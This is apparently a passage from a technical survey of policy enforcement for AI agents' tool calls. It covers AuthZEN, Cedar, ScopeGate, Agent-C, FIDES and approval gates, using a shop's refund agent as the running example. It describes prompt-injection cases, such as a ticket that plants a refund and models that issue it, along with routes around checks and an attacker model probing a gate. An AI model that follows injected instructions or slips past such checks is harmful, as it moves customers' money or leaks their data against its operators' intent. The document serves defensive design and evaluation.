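A gateway from one company may need to consult a PDP from another, which has been difficult. Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* explains that an enforcement point built for Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, does not work with a PDP built for XACML, an older standard, because the two expect different requests.

With the AuthZEN Authorization API, the enforcement point and the decision point don't need to know how the other works internally. Besides the yes-or-no evaluation, Gazitt and colleagues define search endpoints that return the subjects, resources or actions a policy would permit. The shop could use an action search to build the agent's tool list when an employee starts a task, and still check each call later. The API isn't tied to one way of transporting messages, though its initial focus is on HTTPS, according to Janssen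 Project documentation.

AuthZEN does not specify the policy language or where the PEP sits, and it cannot ensure that every call reaches the PEP. A LangGraph hook that follows AuthZEN exactly has the same gaps as any other hook. The PDP's decision also depends on the facts it receives. If the PEP takes the employee's name from the model's output instead of from the login, the PDP may apply the policy correctly but to the wrong person.

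Cerbos, a vendor whose co-founder co-chairs the AuthZEN group, lists profiles for API gateways among the group's next steps. It also lists partial evaluation, in which a PDP works out as much of a decision as it can from incomplete information.

### Observing a call and stopping it

A component can receive every tool call and still be unable to stop any of them, as with LangChain's callbacks, covered earlier. Surapani and colleagues describe logging after execution as a common pattern that helps with audits but cannot prevent irreversible effects. To stop a refund, a check must finish before the money moves, and the dispatcher must wait for the result and not run the tool if the check denies the call. If the dispatcher runs the tool anyway when the check times out, the check cannot block calls during an outage.

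AgentCore has a LOG_ONLY mode for testing new rules by observation, and AWS recommends using it on live traffic before switching to enforcement. Individual policies have a similar setting. The engine evaluates log-only policies alongside active ones, but according to AWS documentation, only the active ones affect the decision. The log may therefore show a denial from a log-only policy for a call that went through, such as a refund.

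According to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, the connection between a gateway and its policy engine has its own enforcement mode, so a team has to check both settings. The most reliable test is to send a forbidden refund in a test environment and look for it in the payment service's records, because the policy log would show a denial in either mode.

### Approval pauses that leave other calls running

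Even a control that blocks actions may cover less than its name suggests. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what agent frameworks do when a run pauses for approval, resumes, is cancelled or times out. The tests used small programs with no language model, so the results depend only on the framework. Each program recorded exactly when an action took effect.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to refund the lamp and email the customer about it, and the developer has required approval only for the refund. The model requests both actions in the same turn. The framework pauses the refund but sends the email on a parallel branch. By the time the employee rejects the refund, the customer has already read that the money is coming. Khan calls this a sibling leak.

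The tests covered LangGraph 1.2.7, LlamaIndex Workflows (llama-index-core 0.14.23), Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 (the successor to AutoGen), the OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7, CrewAI 1.15.1 and LangGraph.js 1.4.7 (the JavaScript version of LangGraph).

| Control | Failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A parallel action took effect during the pause | All except CrewAI, which has no approval step before a tool runs |
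| Resuming | An action from before the pause ran a second time | LangGraph and LangGraph.js; not LlamaIndex, Microsoft or OpenAI |
| Cancellation | An action took effect after the caller saw the run as cancelled | All six; in the Python frameworks, with tools on worker threads |
| Timeout | An action took effect after the deadline | LangGraph, Microsoft and LangGraph.js, after they had reported the timeout; CrewAI, which reported it late |

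LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in timeout for a run, so their results come from deadlines Khan set in the surrounding Python code. The differences between frameworks suggest that some of the failures are avoidable. OpenAI's SDK, for instance, does not allow its timeout on a kind of tool it could not interrupt.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows to find the limits of the sibling leak. All 577 parallel actions scheduled in the same step as the pause took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval step on its own path did, and neither did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step. LangGraph's approval step therefore reliably holds back whatever comes after it, which fits the earlier test in which an approval step held back shell commands. The shop's developer could prevent the misleading email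 by sending the email only after the approval step.

Live models then ran three tasks in LangGraph that were likely to produce parallel calls. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Out of 300 runs per model, this happened in 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. It happened every time a model requested the calls together, largely because the test workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. Khan agrees that this result is close to what the mechanism predicts. GPT-4o produced similar numbers in LlamaIndex (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

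Another test used a support ticket containing an injected refund request. GPT-4o requested the refund together with harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Across four models, this happened in 121 runs, and the refund took effect during the pause in all of them.

These rates do not measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude usually made consequential calls one at a time. Of the 71 turns with a call that would need approval, none also contained a harmless lookup, though GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in nine of its 52 turns. But when Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that needed two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and sending an email is such a task, so the shop may be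 more exposed than the benchmark suggests.

Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, mostly from users of LangGraph. None describes a parallel action taking effect while a person was deciding. The problem may be rare, or people may not notice it.

### A gate outside the framework

To fix these failures, Khan built SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. A wrapper around each tool submits the action to SoundGate and performs it only if SoundGate returns "release". The submission identifies the action by its run and a stable key, such as "refund for order 4471". SoundGate holds an action marked for approval until someone approves or rejects it, and a rejected action stays rejected. It never releases the same action twice within a run, and it refuses everything from a cancelled run.

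With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs or in any of the 400 runs with the injected ticket. SoundGate also blocked the other failures in each framework where they had occurred. In 20 ordinary τ-bench tasks, it let through all 20 legitimate changes that the agent submitted, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

SoundGate holds only actions that the developer has marked, rather than pausing the whole run. The shop would therefore have to mark the email as well as the refund, and the employee would have to reject both. A later section covers approval binding, the separate problem of whether the released refund has the same values as the one the employee approved.

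Even a gate this small is easy to get wrong. During development, Khan found that resubmitting a held action without its approval flag could release it. After fixing this, Khan proved the safety rules for a mathematical model of the gate's logic, then compared the model with the program over 12 million random operations and found no differences. The testing is strong, but the proof covers only the model.

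All of these results apply only to actions that go through the gate. The wrapper takes 22 lines in Python, but finding every tool that needs it is harder. Khan therefore tested several ways to catch or block actions that avoid the wrapper:

| Route | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Every tool that a developer has wrapped | Any tool that someone forgot |
| Source-code scan | Direct calls to listed functions outside the wrapper | Calls that the program constructs as it runs, and third-party code |
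| Isolated network (Linux namespace) | All network traffic from the tool's process | Files, shared memory and local messages between programs |
| Connection filter in the Linux kernel (eBPF) | Connections and messages to any internet address except the gate's | The same local channels |
| System-call filter (seccomp) | File writes, local sockets and shared memory, in the tested profile | Kernel flaws, and tools that gain higher privileges |
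| File rules (Landlock) | Writes outside the tool's own folder | File reads and all channels other than files |

If the wrapper is the only safeguard, a tool that someone forgot to wrap runs unchecked and nobody notices. Adding a network restriction makes that tool fail the first time it tries to connect, so someone will probably investigate. All the kernel restrictions in the table require Linux. In the tests, the restricted process could reach only the gate, which returns decisions but does not carry out refunds. A shop using this setup would also need a proxy at the permitted address to send approved refunds to the payment service.

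Replacing the framework would not necessarily solve the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows that keeps a record of completed steps. Temporal did not repeat actions after resuming, but a parallel action still took effect during an approval pause. Its documentation contains no guarantee that such a pause will hold back parallel actions.

### Finding the paths around a check

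An audit works better if it starts from the effect, because following the agent's calls outward finds only the paths that the team already knows about. For refunds, the shop can ask the payment service for a list of every key and login that can issue one. It then finds out which programs and people hold each one and marks the paths that pass through the PEP. The list might include the support agent, the refunds sub-agent, a nightly script that retries failed payments, a developer's test program and the payment service's own website.

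A source-code scan like Khan's can find some direct calls to the refund function. Running the agent in a test environment where only the proxy is reachable should find more, because every tool with its own connection will fail when the test uses it. Neither method covers programs outside the agent's code, so the list of keys has to come first.

The shop could also match each day's refunds against the PEP's decisions. A refund without a matching decision would reveal a path around the check, though only after the money has moved. Racioppi plans a similar comparison for Mandato, measuring what share of the calls arriving at tool servers have a matching entry in its log, including while parts of the system restart or fail.

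Surapani and colleagues advise teams to answer audit questions with evidence, such as a policy file, a log excerpt or a test result. They ask whether a payment made after an agent reads untrusted text must pass a check that the reading alone would not require, and whether any authorization depends on the model reporting its intent truthfully. They believe the second question has no good answer in most deployments, although they did not survey any.

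For each path that bypasses the PEP, the shop can delete the key, restrict its permissions or route the traffic through the PEP. For example, if the nightly script only needs to read payments and retry charges, its key should not allow refunds. The list goes out of date whenever someone creates a new key, so the shop should update it then rather than wait for the next audit.

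## How a rule decides a single tool call

Wherever the PEP sits, the PDP behind it has to turn a tool name and a handful of values into a decision. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a runtime that developers embed in an application to run an agent's tools under a policy. They treat the decision $d$ as a function of four inputs:

$$d = D(t, a, \Sigma, \mathcal{P})$$

Here $t$ is the tool, $a$ its arguments, $\Sigma$ the runtime state and $\mathcal{P}$ the policy. The result is ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY, where PROMPT means the runtime requests confirmation before running the call. The model's reasons are not an input, so unless the state records where a value came from, a refund caused by an injected instruction gets the same decision as an identical refund the employee wanted.

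A rule $r = \langle q_n, q_a, q_s, o \rangle$ consists of tests on the tool's name ($q_n$), the arguments ($q_a$) and the state ($q_s$), and an outcome $o$. It applies when all three tests succeed. For example, the shop could have a rule that refers the call to a supervisor whenever the tool is `issue_refund`, the amount is above 50 dollars and the session belongs to a trainee.

Two rules can match the same call but give different results, so Agentao applies its rules in a fixed order. It first denies calls that fail its built-in safety checks, then any call that would change data in a read-only session, then calls that match a denial written for the current run. For the remaining calls, it follows the first matching rule from the host application or, if there is none, the first matching rule for the session's mode. If nothing matches, Agentao asks for confirmation when the tool's entry requires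 it and otherwise allows the call.

Jin and colleagues call this procedure conservative. The description fits how the runtime handles unknown tools and malformed calls, which it rejects, but it would allow a call to a registered refund tool that has no rule and no confirmation requirement. They have not measured how well Agentao enforces its policies.

One of their case studies also has a weak rule. A support agent may send a reply to a customer if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9; otherwise, the runtime denies the call. The model fills in that argument itself, so it can determine whether its own message is sent. The PDP can apply the threshold correctly even when there is no evidence that the reply is right.

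### ScopeGate's five stages

ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic built alongside the framework audit, is short enough to follow line by line. Its stages are scope, argument values, a money ceiling, an idempotency key and default denial. In simplified form:

```text
decide(call, context, policy):
    if call.name not in policy.tools:               DENY (scope)
    rule = policy.tools[call.name]

    for each argument k with an allowed set S:
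        if call.args[k] not in S:                   DENY (authorization)

    if rule.money:
        a = call.args[rule.amount_field]
        if not (finite(a) and 0 <= a <= rule.ceiling):

DENY (money)

    if rule.side_effecting and rule.needs_key
       and context has no idempotency key:          DENY (idempotency)

    ALLOW
    on any error:                                   DENY (error)
```

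Suppose the shop's own code fills in the policy from the order records when the employee opens the lamp ticket. The order must be 4471, the account must be `acct_2047`, which belongs to the customer, and the amount may not exceed 100 dollars. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model and that the policy stay fixed during the conversation. Four calls to `issue_refund`, all for order 4471 and all with an idempotency key, then turn out as follows:

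| Amount | Account | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | `acct_2047` | Allow | Every check passes |
| 4,000 | `acct_2047` | Deny (money) | 4,000 is above the ceiling of 100 |
| 40 | `acct_8812` | Deny (authorization) | The account is not in the allowed set |
| NaN ("not a number") | `acct_2047` | Deny (money) | The amount is not a finite number |

By default, the audited frameworks would also run the second and third calls. ScopeGate would still allow a refund of 95 dollars to `acct_2047`, although the lamp cost only 40, because the ceiling is the same for every order. The shop can prevent this by setting the ceiling to the order's price when it builds the policy.

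Under default denial, ScopeGate denies any tool that the policy does not list, but it checks only the arguments that the policy constrains. If the shop's developers add a `currency` argument to the refund tool and forget to constrain it in the policy, the model can set it to any value.

An idempotency key is a label that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. In the algorithm above, ScopeGate checks only that the trusted context contains a key. If the shop's code generates a new key for each retry, ScopeGate will accept every retry and the customer may get several refunds. A key derived from the ticket and order number would stay the same across retries.

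### The amount that was not a number

NaN is a special value that computers use for undefined results, such as zero divided by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. In an early prototype of ScopeGate, the money check denied a refund if `amount > ceiling`, so an amount of NaN passed.

The corrected check allows an amount only if it is a finite number from zero up to the ceiling, and denies everything else, so the developer no longer has to anticipate every bad value. It denies NaN, negative amounts, infinities and lists. It also denies the values true and false, which Python would otherwise treat as 1 and 0.

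Mellafe Zuvic found the bug with a suite of 48 unauthorized calls. The suite includes calls with extra spaces or look-alike letters in account numbers, altered tool names, wrong types, odd amounts and missing keys. The current version allows none of the 48.

In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 played an attacker for 40 rounds, receiving ScopeGate's reason for each denial before trying again. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized calls and correctly allowed its two harmless ones. The other nine attempts were malformed. In a third test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, five each from GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air.

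The same person wrote the control, its policies and the 48 cases, so the suite is best read as a regression test. It has already caught one real bug, and because ScopeGate is deterministic, the results will stay the same until someone changes the code. The suite cannot rule out failures in cases nobody thought to include. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges this limit and leaves longer attacks, timing attacks and policy poisoning through other agents to future work.

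The evidence on legitimate calls is thinner. Even if the ten calls were a random sample of the shop's traffic, a true rate of wrongful denials as high as 26% would be compatible with the result at the usual 95% level:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

They were not a random sample. One hard case for the shop is a refund to a customer whose old card no longer works. ScopeGate would deny a refund to the new account until someone had verified the account and added it to the policy. ScopeGate has no "ask" outcome, so the shop would have to build that review step itself.

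### Putting arguments in a standard form

Several of the 48 cases involve strings that look identical to a person but contain different characters. When a rule lists allowed values, this is mostly a nuisance. `acct_2047` followed by a space is not in the allowed set, so ScopeGate denies the refund and the employee has to try again. When a rule lists forbidden values, an unusual spelling of one of them is not on the list, so the call goes through. The usual remedy is normalization, converting each value to one standard form before comparing it.

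File paths need this most, since a path can begin with the name of a permitted folder and still lead out of it, so the path checks that worked for Lazer and colleagues resolved each path first. Amounts can also be misjudged when the tool and the rule use different units. If the refund tool counts in cents and the rule in dollars, a legitimate 40-dollar refund arrives as 4,000 and fails the ceiling. If the tool counts in dollars and the rule in cents, a rule meant to stop at 100 dollars would permit 10,000 dollars.

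The standard form has to match how the tool reads the value. Converting account numbers to lower case is harmless if the payment service ignores case, but if the service distinguishes `acct_A1` from `acct_a1`, the conversion gives two customers the same account number. The tool should also receive the converted value, because the shop learns little from checking one version if the call runs with another.

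Agentao normalizes each call before making a decision. The normalized call contains the decoded arguments, the tool that the name refers to, and an identifier that links the decision to later log entries. A rule can then test the tool that will run instead of relying on the text of the name.

### Permit and forbid in Cedar

ScopeGate's logic is program code with a table of settings. In Cedar, the policy language of Amazon's AgentCore Gateway, each rule either permits or forbids. Cedar's documentation defines the combination in three steps:

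1. If any forbid rule matches the request, the decision is deny.
2. Otherwise, if at least one permit rule matches, the decision is allow.
3. If no rule matches, the decision is deny.

The order of the rules makes no difference in Cedar, and a forbid rule still applies even if other people add permit rules later. In Agentao, by contrast, an early rule that allows a call can pre-empt a later one that would deny it.

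To evaluate a tool call, the gateway builds a request with four parts, as AWS's *Policy Overview* explains. The principal comes from the caller's access token, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway, and the context contains the arguments. Other facts in the token, such as the user's role, become tags on the principal. A refund rule for the shop might look like this:

```text
permit (
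  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("refund_account") &&
  context.input.account == principal.getTag("refund_account") &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

The rule depends on the shop issuing a short-lived token for each ticket, with the customer's verified account in a `refund_account` field. The shop needs something like this because an ordinary Cedar rule in AgentCore cannot look up an order. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, rules can read the tool's inputs and the caller's tags but cannot define new kinds of records. They can also read the current time, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*.

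Token fields deserve more trust than arguments because the model writes the arguments but cannot alter a signed token, as AWS points out in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. Yet one rule in that post, which forbids refunds more than 90 days after purchase, reads the order date from the tool's input. If the model supplies a wrong date, the rule can allow a refund on an older order, so the date should come from the order records.

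Small details of a condition also matter. The earlier AWS refund example has a stated limit of "$500 or less", but its condition is `amount < 500`, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The condition also has no lower bound. The shop's rule uses `<=` and requires a positive amount. These comparisons work if the tool declares the amount as an integer. AgentCore converts a JSON `number` to a Cedar decimal, which needs different comparison functions and has at most four decimal places. Cedar has no floating-point type, so no Cedar number can be NaN.

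When a rule causes an error, Cedar skips it and evaluates the others. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a calculation whose result exceeds the largest whole number Cedar can store. Its designers considered denying the request instead, but then one faulty rule added to a hundred working ones could shut down the whole application. Skipping a forbid rule is dangerous because a call it should have blocked may go through, whereas a skipped permit rule just grants nothing. Putting the shop's 100-dollar limit inside the permit rule is therefore safer than writing a separate forbid rule. An application can also read the error report that accompanies each decision and deny the call itself.

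Cedar omits loops and stored state, which allows software to analyse its rules mathematically. AWS uses this analysis to find rules that contradict each other. In one example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids their refunds under $500, so gold customers get no refunds at all. The gateway also uses the same rules that decide individual calls to work out which tools would always be denied, and it leaves those tools off the list the agent receives.

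### Rules that act only when they match

AgentSpec, a rule language from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, starts from the opposite default. A rule names a trigger, one or more predicates to check, and an action to enforce. Their main example asks the user before the agent transfers money to anyone who isn't a verified family member. Adapted to the shop, it would be:

```text
rule @inspect_refund
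trigger issue_refund
check !is_customers_account
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A developer has to supply `is_customers_account` as a function that returns true or false. In LangChain, AgentSpec intercepts the agent's loop just before a tool runs and evaluates the rules for that tool. If every predicate in a rule is true, AgentSpec enforces the rule by stopping the agent, asking the user, running a different action or having the model reconsider. If no rule matches, the tool runs.

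Such rules are easy to add to a working agent because they affect only the calls they match. But if someone forgets to write a rule for a tool, the agent can call it freely, whereas Cedar blocks any call that no permit covers. Adding a predicate also narrows a rule. If the shop added "amount over 100" to the rule above, the employee would no longer see refunds of 100 or less to strangers' accounts.

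| System | Outcomes | If several rules match | If no rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentao | Allow, ask, deny | Denials for the current run come first, then the first match | Allow, unless the tool requires confirmation |
| ScopeGate | Allow, deny | Each tool has one rule, and every check must pass | Deny |
| Cedar | Allow, deny | Any forbid wins | Deny |
| AgentSpec | Stop, ask, substitute an action, reconsider | All of them apply | The call runs |

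Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a benchmark of risky programming requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged nothing in two categories because the agent had not written the flawed code that the request described. Excluding the 58 programs in those categories, the rules flagged 91%, which is consistent with the "over 90%" that Wang and colleagues report. In a second benchmark of household robot tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

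The programming rules were written from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. The results are good evidence that the language can express such rules, but much weaker evidence that a developer would think of the right ones beforehand.

A third design, the permission layer in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), puts more kinds of control into one policy. The layer can allow a call, deny it, require approval or transform it. Rules can test an argument against a range, a list or a text pattern, and set limits on calls, retries and cost. The layer can also redact secrets from a tool's output. Redaction keeps the secrets from reaching the model and the logs, but it happens after the tool has run, so it can't undo an action such as a refund. In the paper's algorithm, transformations come after approval, so the tool could run a different version of the call from the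 one a person approved.

Sigdel and Baral replayed recorded sequences of tool calls 225 times with simulated tools. They changed about a fifth of the eligible calls into misuse and added tool failures in some runs.

| Policy | Misuse blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.6% |
| Type checks only | 0% | 35.6% |
| Plus lists of allowed and denied tools | 0% | 35.6% |
| Plus argument constraints and budgets | 59.7% | 13.3% |
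| Plus approvals and redaction | 68.1% | 6.7% |

Type checks and tool lists blocked nothing, which is consistent with the case for per-call authorization. The experiment introduced argument constraints and budgets together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Adding approvals and redaction in the last step made no statistically significant difference to either column.

The two strictest policies wrongly blocked only 6.7% of harmless calls, despite the large drop in completed tasks. Because the call sequences were recorded, no model could respond to a denial with a corrected call, so the figures may overstate the loss for a live agent. They still suggest that the shop should test its rules on ordinary tickets as well as on attacks.

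### Budgets and rate limits

With a ceiling of 100 dollars per refund, an agent could still issue fifty refunds of 100 dollars each. A budget caps the total amount, and a rate limit caps the number of calls in a given time. Both need a running count in the runtime state $\Sigma$, which a plain Cedar rule cannot keep. AWS therefore released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's mathematical analysis is not available for rules that use this history.

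AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples of both kinds of limit. One rule forbids a fourth transfer within five minutes. Another forbids a transfer once the five-minute total, including the current request, reaches 3,000. Under the second rule, if each transfer is 1,000, the engine allows the first two and denies the third.

The total has to count requested payments rather than completed ones. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, the cap is $5,000 and three requests for $2,000 transfers arrive almost at once. None of the transfers has finished when the engine evaluates the third request, so a rule that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero and allows all three. A rule that adds up requests reaches $6,000 and denies the third. However, under this safer rule, a refund that the payment service later rejects still uses up part of the budget.

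AgentCore keeps these counts separately for each session, and the caller chooses the session ID. AWS warns that a caller can reset the count by starting a new session, so the limit does not secure against a determined caller. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a maximum window of 24 hours. If the shop wants to cap all refunds in a day, the payment service or an adapter in front of it should keep the total, because every agent and session draws on the same money there.

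A rule cannot tell from a call's arguments whether a customer's lamp was really broken, and it has no list of allowed values to check an email's text against. Two permitted calls can also do harm together. Suppose a support agent is allowed to read any customer's record and to reply to the customer who opened the ticket. If it reads one customer's address and includes it in a reply to another, a rule that checks each call separately will probably allow both calls.

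## Rules over plans, sequences and data flow

Ana, the customer with the broken lamp, opens a second ticket because a rug she ordered never arrived. The courier may have swapped her parcel with one for Ben, another customer on her street. An employee asks the agent to check both orders and reply to Ana, and along the way the model returns these two calls:

```json
{"name": "read_record", "arguments": {"customer_id": "ben_102"}}
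{"name": "send_email", "arguments": {"to": "ana@example.com", "body": "..."}}
```

Each call passes when checked on its own, but the two calls together leak private data if the body contains Ben's address. An injected instruction could cause this, or the model could include more information than it should. Blocking either tool would stop ordinary support work. A check on the first call would have been enough in the chained-tools experiment by Lazer and colleagues, but here the first call is legitimate.

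The PDP therefore needs information beyond the current call. Researchers have tried rules about the order of calls, labels that follow data from one call to the next, and plans that the agent fixes before it reads anything an outsider wrote.

### Rules about the order of calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each proposed tool call against earlier calls. A `Before` rule requires an earlier call, an `After` rule requires a later one, and a `Seq` rule requires two calls in a given order. Rules can include conditions on arguments, earlier outputs and current data, such as who owns an order.

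One of their rules makes a customer-service agent identify the customer before it opens an order. In simplified notation, it comes to this:

```text
Before   open_order(o)
require  an earlier call  lookup_customer(any email)
where    the lookup found a customer, and that customer owns o
```

In logical form, with $P$ as the restricted tool, $Q$ as the tool that must come first and $T_t$ as the tool called at step $t$, the rule is:

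$$\forall t\,\big(T_t = P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t' < t\,(T_{t'} = Q \wedge \phi)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the two conditions in the last line of the rule, which covers every call that opens an order.

Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of each call with its arguments, its output and the relevant data at that moment. If order 4471 belongs to Ana and order 5120 to Ben, the rule gives these results:

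| Trace so far | Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of Ana's email address, which returned Ana's ID | Open order 4471 | Allowed, because the ID matches the owner |
| Empty | Open order 4471 | Blocked, because no lookup came first |
| Lookup of Ana's email address, which returned Ana's ID | Open order 5120 | Blocked, because the order belongs to Ben |

The rule ensures that a lookup took place, but not that the person writing owns the email address, so anyone who knows Ben's address could pass. This weakness comes from the policy itself, which Agent-C enforces as written.

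The check runs while the model is producing the call. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can read the next-token probabilities, so it generates the tool's name and then each argument separately, discarding any argument of the wrong type. When the call is complete, Agent-C fetches the order's owner and translates the trace, the proposed call and the rules into one logical formula. Z3, a program that determines whether such a formula can be true, then checks whether at least one continuation of the trace would satisfy every rule. If none would, Agent-C discards the call before it reaches the dispatcher and generates another.

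Commercial models usually don't expose these probabilities. When they don't, Agent-C has to wait for the whole call, check it, and prompt the model again if the check fails. In a test using the open model Qwen3-8B, piecewise generation and re-prompting both enforced every rule, but the agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks with piecewise generation and 36.5% with re-prompting.

Looking for a possible continuation matters for `After` rules because an agent that has opened a file has not yet broken a rule that it must close the file later. Agent-C cannot make the model close the file, and if the model ends the session first, Agent-C can only record an error. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the data during the check, which may not hold in a shop with several employees and agents.

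Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They added 17 tasks in each area in which a customer tries to obtain something the policy forbids. Each cell shows the result without Agent-C, then with it:

| Model | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Forbidden retail goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
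| GPT-5 | 71.0% → 73.6% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 3.9% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% → 53.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% | 13.7% → 0% |

No run with Agent-C broke a rule. But as with AgentSpec, the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's own text, so the result is weak evidence that a shop's rules would be complete. The scoring also explains part of the gain in completed tasks. A task counts only if the agent followed the policy, which lowers the unrestricted agent's score. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec's rules (38.7%) than with Agent-C, although only 79.3% of its AgentSpec runs complied with the policy.

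To protect Ben, the shop could forbid the agent from emailing one customer after reading another customer's record. Agent-C's language can express this as a negated `Seq` rule, which would stop the leak. But the rule would also stop the agent from telling Ana that someone is looking into the delay, because it depends on the order of the calls and not on where the email's contents came from.

### Labels that follow the data

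Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and passes that label on to everything derived from the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it (integrity), and lists the people who may read it (confidentiality).

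If an output $z$ derives from inputs $x$ and $y$, its label is the join of theirs:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The join is the least restrictive label that still respects both inputs. The output is untrusted if either input is, and only people who may read both inputs may read the output. For the reply to Ana, this gives:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ticket | Untrusted | Ana and staff |
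| Ben's record | Trusted | Ben and staff |
| A reply written from both | Untrusted | Staff |

FIDES can then enforce a permitted-flow rule, which allows a message only if all its recipients $R$ are among the permitted readers $S$ of its contents ($R \subseteq S$). Ana is not a permitted reader of the reply, so FIDES blocks the email, whether an attacker or a mistake by the model put Ben's address in it. If the agent writes to Ana using only her ticket and her record, FIDES allows the email.

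The rule also blocks a reply that says only "the courier delivered your rug to another address", because that fact came from Ben's record too. To send it, the shop has to declassify the fact by deliberately widening the set of permitted readers. For example, a separate tool could return only the delivery status of Ana's parcel, with Ana as a permitted reader. Somebody has to decide that this status reveals nothing private about Ben.

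A trusted-action rule allows a call, such as a refund, only if untrusted data influenced neither the decision to make it nor the arguments that matter. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) allow an outgoing message if it satisfies either this rule or the permitted-flow rule, reasoning that a disclosure decided in a trusted context is intentional. That reasoning fits an employee who asks the agent to forward a document better than it fits Ben's case, where a model can confuse two customers without any attacker. The shop should therefore always apply the permitted-flow rule to emails with customer data.

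Labels also spread quickly. Nobody can reliably determine which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so a simple agent has to label each output with the join of all the labels in the prompt. Once the agent reads Ana's ticket, its whole conversation is untrusted, and the trusted-action rule blocks every later refund.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES slows this spread by storing restricted data in variables. For a ticket that concerns only Ana's order, the steps could be:

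1. The agent reads the ticket. The main model receives a variable name, such as `#ticket_0`, in place of the text.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to draft a reply from `#ticket_0` and Ana's record. FIDES stores the draft as `#reply_0`.
3. The main model calls `send_email` with `#reply_0` as the body. FIDES inserts the text, checks its label and sends the email if the policy allows it.

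The main model plans all three steps without reading the ticket, so its context remains trusted. It can open a variable to read the contents, but its context then takes on that variable's label.

As a middle course, FIDES can also restrict the second model to answering yes or no. The label records this restriction, and a policy may accept the answer in an otherwise trusted context because one bit can hardly contain an instruction. An outsider can still influence the answer, however, and $k$ such answers together can select among $2^k$ outcomes. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature.

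They tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in which attackers can plant instructions in emails, files and web pages. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With its policy checks off, FIDES let 21 through. With the checks on, none succeeded, but the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
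|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks hardly affected the basic agent on travel tasks, because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks. FIDES did worse on these tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

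The perfect security result depends on the labels, which Costa and colleagues derived from the benchmark. If AgentDojo contained an attack through a field, they labelled that field untrusted everywhere. A shop's developers have no such list of attacked fields, and they might label everything in the payment system's replies as trusted, including delivery notes. FIDES would then place a delivery note containing an injected instruction directly in the trusted context, and every check would pass.

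FIDES also does not track what an agent's choices reveal. If the agent sends Ana one of two standard messages depending on Ben's record, neither message contains his data, but Ana can learn something about the record from which one she receives. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent reads something private.

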